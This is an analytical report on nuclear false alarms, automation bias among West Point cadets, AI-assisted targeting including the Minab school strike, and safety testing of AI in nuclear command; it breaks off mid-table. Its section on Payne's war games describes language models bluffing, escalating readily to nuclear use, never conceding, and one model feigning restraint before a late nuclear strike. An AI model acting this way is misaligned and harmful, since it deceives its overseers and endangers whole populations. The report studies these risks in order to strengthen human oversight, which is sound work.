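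Time mattered in every case, and there was little of it. A conference that takes almost six minutes to dismiss an alarm uses about as much time as a president might have to decide. On the standard figures, missiles from submarines near the coast could have begun landing soon afterwards. The officers had enough time partly because nobody had to fire anything while they were checking. In the fall of 1979, according to the National Security Archive (2019), Odom argued against launching on warning because the sensors were "just not good enough". After the June alarms, he urged Brzezinski in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* to build forces that could ride out an attack and respond when the president chose, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

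People were free to disbelieve the machine in all four cases, and without that freedom none of the other safeguards would have helped. Brown told Carter that the system placed "human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". In *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, the State Department's Bartholomew (1980) was more relaxed, assuring the secretary of state that the computer performed only a "burglar alarm function" and played no direct role in decisions to retaliate.

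The description is accurate, but it leaves out how much followed from the burglar alarm without anyone's judgment. Strategic Air Command's controller had to send crews to the bombers whenever the screen showed missiles, whether or not he believed it. Pacific Command's aircraft took off because of a conference called to say that nothing was happening. Hart and Goldwater call the bomber alert "a prudent step", and it was reversible. But in both cases written procedure had made people act automatically, and the Joint Chiefs changed the rules in June 1980 to restore judgment. Freedom to disbelieve a warning also helps only if a person has a reason to doubt it. The officers in Nebraska got theirs from a separate line to the sensors. Experiments on trust in machines can test whether officers would still doubt software that had been right a thousand times.

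### Alarms that ended well

None of the false alarms available for study ended in nuclear war. If one had, its lessons would be very different, and there might be no one left to study it. Historians can therefore learn a good deal from these cases about how people stopped false alarms, but very little about how likely those people were to fail.

Four cases are also too few to support much confidence. If each alarm had had a one-in-five chance of leading to war, all four would still have ended safely about 41 percent of the time. In a 1980 memorandum quoted by Time, Brown assured Carter that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" on ambiguous computer information, but nothing in the record could justify "no chance". The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarized by the National Security Archive, thinks the same faults could have turned out worse during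 a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

The Soviet Union might also have reacted to an American alert. After the June alarms, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers could see such an alert on their warning systems and respond, setting off a chain reaction. An official could say only that he hoped the Soviets had "as secure a system as we do". Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had already complained to Carter about the November alarm, writing that errors in such matters must be excluded "not 99 but all 100 per cent".

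Selection also makes false alarms look more dangerous than most of them were, because the worst ones became famous while thousands of others ended at a duty officer's desk. None of the American alarms reached a missile attack conference, let alone a launch order. Hart and Goldwater concluded that "in no way" had the United States been close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980. GAO wrote that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis", a more modest claim than those in many later retellings.

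The four cases can't be used to estimate a probability, but they can still show how the checks worked. For example, if the documents are reliable, officers in Nebraska looked at the direct sensor data and found nothing there.

Some accounts of the false alarms are more reliable than others. The American alarms are documented in memoranda, timelines, an inquiry by two senators and an audit. The accounts of Petrov and Yeltsin depend mostly on what the two men said afterwards, and the story of Petrov's refusal may have become more clear-cut as people retold it.

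Official records have their own bias. Brown advised Carter to be "brutally honest internally" but to pursue the repairs "with a minimum of publicity". The officers who told Senator Hart that they had doubted the November warning from the beginning were justifying their conduct to someone who could cut their budget. Once people know an alarm was false, they also tend to remember having known it all along. The most trustworthy findings are those that don't flatter the people who reported them, such as NORAD's admission that it couldn't see its own outgoing messages.

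### Why most alarms are false

Counts published by Hart and Goldwater show that the famous cases were a small share of the alerts officers reviewed. Between January 1979 and June 1980, when no attack occurred, officers held 3,703 routine missile display conferences, most of them about heat sources or harmless launches that the sensors had picked up. They held another 147 about signals that might have indicated a threat to North America. They also held four threat assessment conferences, one of which concerned real Soviet missiles fired in a training exercise.

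Good sensors produce this result too, because attacks are so rare. As an invented example, suppose that a country will suffer one nuclear attack in 1,000 years, and that its satellites are certain to detect it but also raise ten false alarms a year. Over the 1,000 years, its officers will face 10,000 false alarms and one real one. If they know nothing else when an alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is about one in 10,000.

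We can add a radar that works on a different physical principle. We assume that it would detect 99 percent of real attacks and would, by chance, show a matching false signal during only one in 1,000 of the satellites' false alarms.

| | False alarms in 1,000 years | Real attacks in 1,000 years | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites alone raise the alarm | 10,000 | 1 | About 1 in 10,000 |
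| Radar agrees | 10 | 0.99 | About 1 in 11 |
| Radar is working and shows nothing | 9,990 | 0.01 | About 1 in 1,000,000 |

The radar is most useful in the case shown in the last row, where it lets officers dismiss 9,990 of the 10,000 false alarms with great confidence. This is roughly what happened in November 1979 and June 1980. When the radar also detects an attack, the warning becomes about 900 times more believable, which is reason enough to wake the president. But on these figures, the odds are still ten to one against an attack, so officers would be right to keep asking whether the pattern made sense and whether anything in world politics could explain it.

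The one in 1,000 chance of two faults coinciding assumes that the faults are unrelated. It no longer applies if something can make both sensors appear to report the same false attack.

### When software merges the feeds

Suppose the country in the example replaces its two displays with one. A program combines the satellite and radar data and shows officers a single picture of the attack, with a statement that both sensors confirm it. Suppose also that in one out of ten false satellite alarms, a flaw makes the program misread the radar data as matching the satellite report.

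About 1,000 false alarms would then be labeled "confirmed by both sensors" over the 1,000 years, instead of ten. A confirmed alarm would have about a one-in-1,000 chance of being real, but the officers had been trained to expect one in 11. The country would have lost most of the benefit of having two sensors even though both were working perfectly, and nobody could tell this from the screen.

A flaw of this kind could come from ordinary training. In simulated attacks, radar tracks would repeatedly follow satellite detections. A model trained on those simulations might treat missing tracks as a gap in coverage and fill it in, even though their absence would be the most valuable information available.

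A merged display can also hide a disagreement between sensors, even when it makes no error. If the satellites strongly indicate an attack and the radar shows nothing, the program might report a 60 percent probability. It might report the same figure when both sensors have picked up something faint. An officer should look for a fault in the satellite system in the first case and wait for better data in the second, but can't tell from the figure which case it is.

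Officers at other command posts are little help in catching a false alarm if they all see the same data. In June 1980, one clue that the alarm was false was that screens in Nebraska and at the Pentagon showed different numbers of missiles. GAO complained in 1985 that NORAD's computers and those of other commands did not process data identically. The system was badly managed and the criticism was fair, since officers lose time when they cannot agree on what they see, but making every computer work alike would also have removed the discrepancy that helped expose the 1980 alarm.

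The software's source of data also matters. A program that relied on NORAD's computers would probably have mistaken the 1979 simulation for a real attack, as Herbert Lin argues, but one connected directly to the sensors could have identified the alarm as false within seconds.

Software could strengthen the old protection by comparing the feeds and flagging any conflict between them, without trying to resolve it. An officer would see, for example, that the satellites report 200 missiles but the radar is working and has detected none. In November 1979 officers needed most of a minute to notice such a conflict themselves. The Pentagon recently asked for software that combines information on missile threats into one picture and shows where that information came from. This software could serve the purpose if its display linked to each sensor's own data and not merely to a label naming the sensor.

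Even so, the officer would need a way to check the program. One way would be to follow the model of the 1980 arrangement. Each type of sensor would keep a direct line to the command posts, separate software would process its data, and no one could raise readiness on the basis of the combined sensor data alone. Hart and Goldwater also recommended keeping the people who assess an attack separate from those who respond to it. The same reasoning supports separating a program that judges warnings from one that proposes targets.

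A second path costs money, and for years at a time it will appear only to repeat what the main display shows. Budget officials will be tempted to cut it, much as they refused NORAD a separate test computer before November 1979.

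## Whether people still judge for themselves when a machine advises them

Separate access to sensor data doesn't help an officer who has stopped looking at it. If the warning software has been right every day for years, he may accept its output without checking. Psychologists call this automation bias, which means following a machine's advice when the available evidence shows it is wrong. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right.

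| | The person follows the machine | The person overrules the machine |
|---|---|---|
| The machine is wrong | Automation bias, as in the Patriot missile accidents of 2003 | A good catch, as when Petrov rejected the Soviet alarm of 1983 |
| The machine is right | Sensible use | Algorithm aversion, as when the USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner in 1988 |

Keeping a human in the process improves decisions only if that person overrules the machine more often when it is wrong than when it is right. Decisions stay the same if the person always agrees, and get worse if the person overrules a good machine at random.

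### The West Point experiment

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) present their experiment as the first direct test of automation bias in a military group. In May 2025 they recruited 236 cadets from a compulsory international relations course at West Point, the US Army's academy, after emailing 529 and offering a tiny amount of course credit. Half of the participants finished in 12 minutes or less.

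Each cadet looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one was friendly or hostile, using the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. The cadets did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones. In the five easier rounds, they had ten seconds and could see enough of the aircraft to identify it. In the five harder rounds, they had seven seconds and one of the three features was completely hidden.

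After a cadet answered, a supposed team member offered advice, and the cadet could keep or change the answer. The instructions described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. In some rounds the cadet received no advice. Kahn and colleagues decided at random whether the advice was right, so it was correct only about half the time, regardless of how the adviser was described.

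The comparison group was the 702 civilians aged 25 or younger who had attended university and had done the same task in 2022 for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries. The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants could check the advice against the picture in those rounds.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
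|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% (20 rounds) | 9.0% (143 rounds) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% (229 rounds) | 45.1% (718 rounds) |
| Adjusted estimate of switching to a wrong answer, in rounds with wrong advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

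The cadets' 3.9 percent and 8.3 percent both measure how often they followed wrong advice, but as shares of different totals. Kahn and colleagues got 3.9 percent by dividing the 20 times this happened by all 516 rounds, including those in which the AI was right. For 8.3 percent, they counted only the rounds with wrong advice, roughly half of the total, and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes toward AI. The smaller total accounts for nearly all of the difference, as it does for the civilians' 9.0 and 18.2 percent.

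The larger figures are the better measure of how often people go along with a machine that is wrong. Cadets did so about one time in 12 and civilians more than one time in six. The estimate for cadets is imprecise because they made only 20 such mistakes (95 percent confidence interval, 4.4 to 12.1 percent). Even the larger figures understate the effect of bad advice, because participants whose first answer was already wrong had no right answer to give up.

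The figure of about 45 percent must count some cadets who kept a correct answer as having rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues recorded algorithm aversion whenever the AI was right and the participant didn't switch, and they conclude that both groups were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44 percent of them, which makes about 520 rounds with advice. That almost exactly matches the 516 in the table, so the total must include rounds in which the cadet had already identified the aircraft correctly and the AI agreed.

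The two groups scored almost the same on this measure. But it does not show how often either group rejected advice that would have corrected a mistake, and Kahn and colleagues say it cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

### Why the cadets did better

Skill may explain some of the gap. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice aircraft right, while the civilians got 52 percent, barely better than chance. A person who is guessing has good reason to take advice from a system that has supposedly passed extensive tests. But the gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, so skill is unlikely to explain all of it.

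Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI explains the difference between the cadets and the civilians. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and were both more enthusiastic about its benefits and more worried about its dangers. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people. But in the statistical model, neither knowledge of AI nor attitudes toward it predicted who would follow wrong advice. The difference could also reflect how West Point selects its students, or the fact that the civilians answered three years earlier, when far fewer people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that the training was responsible.

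Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that their adviser had been extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to civilians. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-judged trust, since it is sensible to rely more on a tested system. But in this experiment the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the untested one, and the cadets had no way of knowing that. An officer who trusts warning software because somebody has certified it is in much the same position, since his trust is justified only if the certification is reliable.

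### What the experiment could not test

Participants had to give their own answer before they saw any advice. This probably helped them resist bad advice, because they had already looked at the aircraft and committed to an answer. A warning officer with a merged display may see the software's conclusion first, or see only that, so he might do worse than the cadets. A simple remedy would be to have officers record what the direct sensor feeds show before the software's conclusion appears. Kahn and colleagues cite supporting research, which found that the most effective designs make people verify the output independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust.

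The experiment covered errors of commission, in which a person acts on bad advice, but not errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. When no advice arrived, participants moved on to the next aircraft. In nuclear warning, a filter that discarded real missile tracks would cause errors of omission.

The advice was also much less reliable than any software a military would buy, and participants got no feedback that might have let them build trust in it. Trust tends to grow with reliability. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review in which Lyell and Coiera reported that people consistently made more automation-bias errors with machines that were always highly accurate than with machines whose accuracy varied.

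People may catch a smaller share of a machine's mistakes when those mistakes are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose an officer reviews ten verdicts a day. If the software is right 90 percent of the time, it makes about one mistake a day, which keeps him in practice, and he might catch nine out of ten. If it is right 99.99 percent of the time, it makes about one mistake every three years, and he might catch only one in ten.

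| | Mistakes by the software in a year | Mistakes that the officer misses in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time, officer catches nine in ten | 365 | About 36 |
| Right 99.99% of the time, officer catches one in ten | About 0.4 | About 0.3 |

The more accurate system is still much safer overall, but the officer now catches very few of its remaining mistakes. A government that approved the software because it expected officers to catch its errors would be relying on a safeguard that had largely disappeared.

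The experiment's other limits are more obvious. The participants were students who worked alone, for a few seconds at a time, with nothing at stake. Nobody outranked them or expected a particular answer. Kahn and colleagues want the experiment repeated with sergeants, other services and mid-career officers, who might be more or less prone to these errors. The results still count against the assumption that military people will defer to any machine. Some scholars have assumed this because officers work under time pressure and constantly use automated systems.

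### A little knowledge of AI

The civilians came from a larger survey that Horowitz and Kahn used to study how a person's background in AI affects reliance on it. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one score. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent for people with middling scores and fell to 16 percent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject.

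If the pattern holds in governments, the people most likely to rely too heavily on AI would be those who use it often and have never studied how it fails. Many senior officials could fit that description. But the evidence for the downward part of the curve is weaker than the size of the survey suggests. Three quarters of the answers came from people who scored below about 0.31 on a scale that runs to 1, and only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly. Changing an answer also wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice was right half the time.

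Two simpler results are more relevant to nuclear warning. People changed their answers more often when the picture was hard to read, and less often when they had done well in practice. A warning officer facing a strange signal would find it hard to read and would never have practiced on a real attack, so he would be more likely to follow the machine.

Horowitz and Kahn chose aircraft identification partly because junior personnel do this kind of work, "rather than elites working in the White House". Their findings therefore apply more to the officer who assesses a warning than to the president who acts on it.

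### The Patriot and the *Vincennes*

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system that distinguishes friendly aircraft from hostile ones. They describe how an error in an automated aid set off a series of human and machine failures. The units' standard practice of relying on the automated settings by default made matters worse.

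The Patriot accidents are a standard example of automation bias, but the word "bias" suggests a weakness in the operators, who were partly doing what their organization expected. Kahn and colleagues make a similar distinction. If commanders write procedures that tell people to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the commanders are at fault, and better training for the operators wouldn't fix the problem. The duty officer who alerted the American bombers in 1980 was also following standing instructions.

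The crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake in July 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues' brief account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgment.

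The crew of the *Vincennes* used their judgment to fire. This complicates the usual argument for a human in the loop, because Petrov's story encourages people to think of human judgment as a restraint. In a nuclear crisis, leaders who already expected an attack might dismiss software that reported none, or take its silence as a sign that the enemy had blinded the sensors. A rule that people may always overrule the machine protects against its false alarms, but it also lets them act on a mistaken belief that they are under attack.

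A government could let any responsible officer who doubted an alarm stop the launch process, but let nobody advance it unless the sensors indicated an attack. This rule would not have prevented either Patriot accident, because the operators didn't doubt the alarm. It would also fit badly with the American system, in which the president can order a launch on any evidence or none, and it would make it harder to respond to a real attack that disabled the sensors.

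### AI-assisted targeting in the war with Iran

The American campaign against Iran in 2026 gave people much more experience of working with AI advice, though little of it is public. Maven, the Pentagon's system for combining surveillance data and identifying possible targets, supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters. Kahn and colleagues report that before the campaign, one Army corps had used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. The corps needed 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the older cell.

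On 28 February 2026, at least two missiles hit an elementary school and a neighboring pharmacy in the Iranian town of Minab. They killed at least 157 people, most of them children, according to Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian harm. The United States said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby Revolutionary Guard base, but by June it had not officially admitted harming civilians. As of July, the Pentagon had not formally released its findings, according to the Associated Press (2026).

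Most of what is known about AI's role in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, comes from anonymous officials. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators blamed the strike on flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan (2026) summarizes the report in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, though the headline gives AI as the only cause. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

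Others dispute that AI was responsible, or stress human failures. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Anthropic's model Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Anthropic's chief executive has said he does not know whether or how the military used Claude to select targets in Iran, according to Amnesty International USA.

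David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right. If so, the strike hit the school even though it met the formal standard that governments promise for nuclear weapons. His answer does not establish whether the person who approved the target had the time, the staff or any reason to question it.

Minab is weak evidence of automation bias as psychologists define it, because nobody outside the inquiry knows what the person who approved the target saw. A human analyst working from the same outdated file might have made the same mistake. If Bloomberg's account is right, the more important failure was in the organization, which had fewer people to check targets even though its software produced them faster. The case resembles the Patriot accidents in this respect.

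US Central Command responded by tightening its targeting procedures and expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). The AI checks could help if they use new images that the targeting software did not use, but if both programs rely on the same files, the checking software will tend to confirm the targeting software's mistakes.

It is also unclear whether AI has made targeting better or worse overall. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or improved accuracy. A rise in deaths after the military adopted Maven doesn't prove that Maven caused it, since campaigns differ in size and targets. But Maven's advocates can't cite the death toll as evidence that the system reduced harm.

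Early reports about Israel's Lavender system, including the account of 20-second approvals, should be treated with similar caution. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 Washington Post article, think the initial picture of operators with only seconds to decide was probably wrong. They attribute how Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, the decisive choice here too was a policy set before any operator used the system.

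### Language models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

The advice in the aircraft experiment was either right or wrong. A language model advising on a nuclear crisis would give opinions that nobody could check against a picture, so it matters what kind of opinions it tends to give.

The best-known evidence comes from the King's College London study that Robert Peters cited, Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Payne had three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modeled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

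On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced a move and then chose its actual move, so the announcement could be a bluff. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, which ranged from complete surrender through diplomatic protests and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. The models were given descriptions of the options but not the numbers Payne had assigned to them. At the nuclear levels, an accident had a 5 to 15 percent chance of raising the move above the one the model had chosen.

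In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached "Limited Nuclear Use" (a strike on a military target) or a higher option, which Payne counted as tactical nuclear use. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice turned lesser nuclear moves by GPT-5.2 into strategic war.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached limited nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
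| Games in which it reached a strategic nuclear threat or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear wars | None | One, by choice | Two, by accident |
| Games won without a deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Games won with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

The 95 percent figure may include a game or two in which no nuclear weapon was used, because two of the options above Payne's threshold are threats against cities. A press release from King's College London describes the models as "threatening nuclear strikes" in 95 percent of scenarios, whereas Payne's paper refers to actual use. On either reading, the models resorted to nuclear weapons very readily. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

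The rules of the game encouraged this behavior. On each turn, the side that made the more aggressive move gained territory in proportion to the difference in aggression, and enough territory won the game. Threatening to destroy cities gained little until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so both sides had a reason to use one. The models weren't given the formula, but they received the results of every turn. Some of the instructions also encouraged aggression. In one scenario, the models were told that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that "all options must be considered".

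A real leader would also lose cities, allies and perhaps his own family, but the score didn't include these losses. Payne's games therefore show only what these models do when the rules reward escalation, and the models might not escalate under other rules.

Payne's games do not show that language models are more warlike than people, because no humans played. A New York Post headline called the models "more willing to start nuclear war than human counterparts", and AI Frontiers describes the headline as accurate. Payne points out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but real leaders have never faced his scoring system.

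According to Payne, an earlier simulation by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to the scenario's wording. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had found that several models tended to escalate in simpler conflicts. Both studies tested models several generations old, so they are now mainly of historical interest. The models Payne tested are no longer current either, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released more capable ones since February 2026. His 21 games were also too few to give precise rates even for the models he tested.

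Payne's finding about deadlines may hold true for longer than his percentages. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every game against the other models. When it played the same countries in games with a fixed end, it used or threatened to use nuclear weapons every time and won three quarters of its games. The deadline may not have been the only cause, because those scenarios also differed in other ways, such as putting the regime's survival at stake.

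### From leader to adviser

Payne's results come from models playing leaders, so they can't be used to predict what a model would recommend as an adviser. Payne acknowledges that no one proposes letting these models make nuclear decisions. A model playing a leader has a side, a goal and a score, while an adviser answers questions from someone who can ignore it. The same model might give much more cautious answers if an officer asked it to list the risks of each option.

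AI Frontiers argues that political leaders would never blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgment, because they don't lack self-confidence. It adds that only 3 percent of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". This is a plausible account of presidents, but advice can influence a leader who doesn't follow it blindly, as Shanahan's worry about unlabeled assessments illustrates. The analysts and staff officers who prepare the leader's briefing are also under more pressure to agree with their tools than the leader is. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* accepts that machines won't make launch decisions and predicts that they will mainly affect how people think about escalation and risk.

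Some of Payne's results do concern an adviser's work. The models had to forecast the other side's next move on every turn, much as Peters wants AI to forecast China's. In games without deadlines, Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points on Payne's scale, which runs to 1,000. Near the bottom of the scale, 85 points is roughly the distance between a diplomatic protest and deep air strikes. In two games with deadlines, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stop short of nuclear use, citing GPT-5.2's habit of threatening more than it carried out, and then suffered a strategic nuclear attack. These were forecasts about other language models, so they don't directly measure how well a model would predict a human leader.

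Payne's models did not make concessions, and this would matter in an adviser too. A president who asks for options needs to hear about the ones that let both sides step back, and the models did not choose these even when they were on the list. Staff could partly correct for this by requiring every set of options to include one, but a ranking that always put that option last would be harder to correct.

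Neither Kahn and colleagues, who studied people receiving simple advice, nor Payne, who studied models that advised no one, tested whether an officer could tell good strategic advice from bad when it came from a language model. Judging such advice would be harder than noticing a misidentified aircraft, so the officer would have to rely more on the model's reputation. Relying on reputation misled Payne's players. In one game with a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear campaign on turn 19. A military staff that had rehearsed with such a model only in exercises without time pressure would know it as a cautious adviser.

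## How an AI component could be tested before it is trusted

Before the American military accepts a new part for a nuclear weapon, it assesses the part through a formal process called surety, which covers the weapon's safety, security and control from design to retirement. Engineers developed this process for switches, locks and conventional software, and it would be hard to apply to a model that judges whether an attack is under way.

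### The surety standards

The main public rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024). They require design features and procedures to prevent four things:

1. a nuclear explosion from a weapon in an accident, or from one that a crew has jettisoned;
2. deliberate arming or launch without a proper order;
3. inadvertent arming or launch;
4. unauthorized access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to a weapon's loss or unauthorized launch.

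When the Pentagon released this version, an official said the standards had not substantively changed since 1960, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* (2024). An older U.S. Air Force version required only "adequate security" in the fourth standard and did not mention digital access. The Pentagon defines "prevent" as making an event less likely, not impossible.

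The second standard makes an exception for launches "directed by competent authority", so a president who ordered a launch because of a false warning would not breach any of the four standards. The Pentagon defines a nuclear weapon system as the weapon, its means of delivery and their support equipment, which seems to leave out a warning satellite or a program that drafts the president's briefing. A separate directive on the safety of nuclear command and control is classified, so outsiders can't tell what test an AI component in a warning center would have to pass.

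Under the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), the chance of a nuclear explosion before a warhead receives its enabling signals must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident. When its staff and contractors handle nuclear explosives, the department normally requires two independent measures against every credible path to an unintended explosion. It wants them to eliminate a hazard if possible, then to use engineered protection, and to rely on procedures only where engineering can't do the job. An officer's check of an AI program's output would count as a procedure, the least preferred kind of protection, although governments offer human involvement as their main safeguard against AI.

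Engineers check the first limit by studying each barrier separately and combining the results, because they cannot test a billion warheads. If two independent switches each fail in one accident in 1,000, both should fail in about one accident in a million. The calculation is credible because the switches are simple and fail for physical reasons that engineers can reproduce in a laboratory.

### Checking the software

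Software also needs certification before it is used in nuclear operations, and the Army, Navy and Air Force each certify their own systems. A Pentagon testing office independently reports on realistic trials, including those of command systems. Air Force developers must follow the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), a 60-page manual. Air Force engineers were rewriting it in June 2025, according to Air Force Materiel Command's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025).

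For the most critical programs, the Air Force adds a second check by an organization with no technical, managerial or financial ties to the developer. The organization's analysts test whether the safety functions work correctly and look for anything the program can do that it was not intended to do.

Congress requires regular assessments of the larger system. The U.S. Code's *Biennial assessment and report on the delivery platforms for nuclear weapons* requires officials to assess the safety, security and reliability of the delivery systems and the command system every even-numbered year. The code's *Annual assessment of cyber resiliency of nuclear command and control system* also requires a yearly study of how well the command system would withstand cyberattacks.

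### Fail-safe reviews

A system can fail even when most of its parts work. NORAD's system failed in June 1980 because of one faulty circuit and a badly designed test message. A fail-safe review looks for such weaknesses by examining how a whole nuclear force could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority.

Defense Secretary Dick Cheney commissioned the first major American review in the early 1990s, led by the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick. According to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), the committee tried to stay independent by hearing from experts outside government, using red teams (people assigned to attack a plan and find its weak points) and considering dissenting views. Its mandate included the risk of nuclear war from an "unexpected technological breakthrough".

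The committee considered coded locks for nuclear weapons at sea, and the Navy's missile submarines had them by 1996 or 1997. It also examined ways to destroy a missile after launch, but little is public about what it recommended or what the Pentagon did, and much of the report is still classified. The locks are good evidence that a review can lead to a real change, but we can tell little from them about how well the Pentagon carried out the rest.

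Congress ordered another review in the defense act for fiscal 2022. According to NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*, the reviewers were to examine warning systems as well as weapons and look for ways to prevent mistaken use after a false warning. That scope goes beyond the four surety standards. NTI, which campaigned for the review, reports that it ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing, but does not give the review's findings.

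The two reviews were about 30 years apart, but AI companies now release new models every few months. A review that ended in 2024 could not have tested the models released since then.

### Three assumptions that AI may undo

Isabelle Williams, a senior director at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), argued in September 2026 that governments need a new generation of fail-safe reviews. In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, she writes that three assumptions behind earlier reviews may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central, and that people can adequately test new technology. She adds that most developers of advanced AI do not understand nuclear operations and many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI.

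The first assumption was never entirely true, since nobody designed NORAD's circuit to report 2,020 missiles. But engineers could recognize the failure because they knew what the message should have contained. A learned model can mistake an unusual reflection for a rocket while every part of it works normally. Its developers never wrote down how it should treat that reflection, so reviewers have no specification to check the model's output against.

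Whether human judgment remains central depends on what officers see and how often they practice without the software. Williams wants governments to find out where they use AI and what weaknesses it creates. That would be a sensible start, particularly because a language model's output can enter a nuclear assessment through an ordinary intelligence report. But even with a complete inventory, reviewers would still be relying on the third assumption, that they can test what they find.

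### A limit on the chance of an accidental launch

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose judging command systems by their results. They think a promise to keep a human in the loop gives false comfort because the risk of an accidental launch could still be high. They want states to agree on a maximum probability for such a launch, for instance one in 10 million a year, and then show that their combination of people, AI and older equipment stays below it.

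The idea comes from the regulation of nuclear power. Regulators once prescribed several backup systems without calculating how likely each kind of accident was. This began to change in 1975, when analysts for the Reactor Safety Study mapped the chains of failures that could release radioactive material and estimated the probability of each. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expanded its research into these methods. By 1986 it had set a benchmark of less than one large release per million years of reactor operation.

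The NRC also began to specify some results without saying how to achieve them. It illustrates this approach with a skydiving rule that requires the parachute to open above 5,000 feet but lets the skydiver either pull a cord or use an automatic device. Saltini and Pan think a similar rule would suit nuclear-armed states, which are likely to use AI in different ways.

To calculate the risk, analysts would draw an event tree. They start with something going wrong, such as a model inventing threat data, and estimate the chance that each later safeguard fails. Multiplying these chances gives the risk from that starting point, and adding the results for all starting points gives the total. Here is an example with invented figures:

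| Step | Officers check the sensors separately | Officers see only a merged display |
|---|---|---|
| The model invents threat data | Once every two years | Once every two years |
| Automatic checks miss it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Warning officers miss it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
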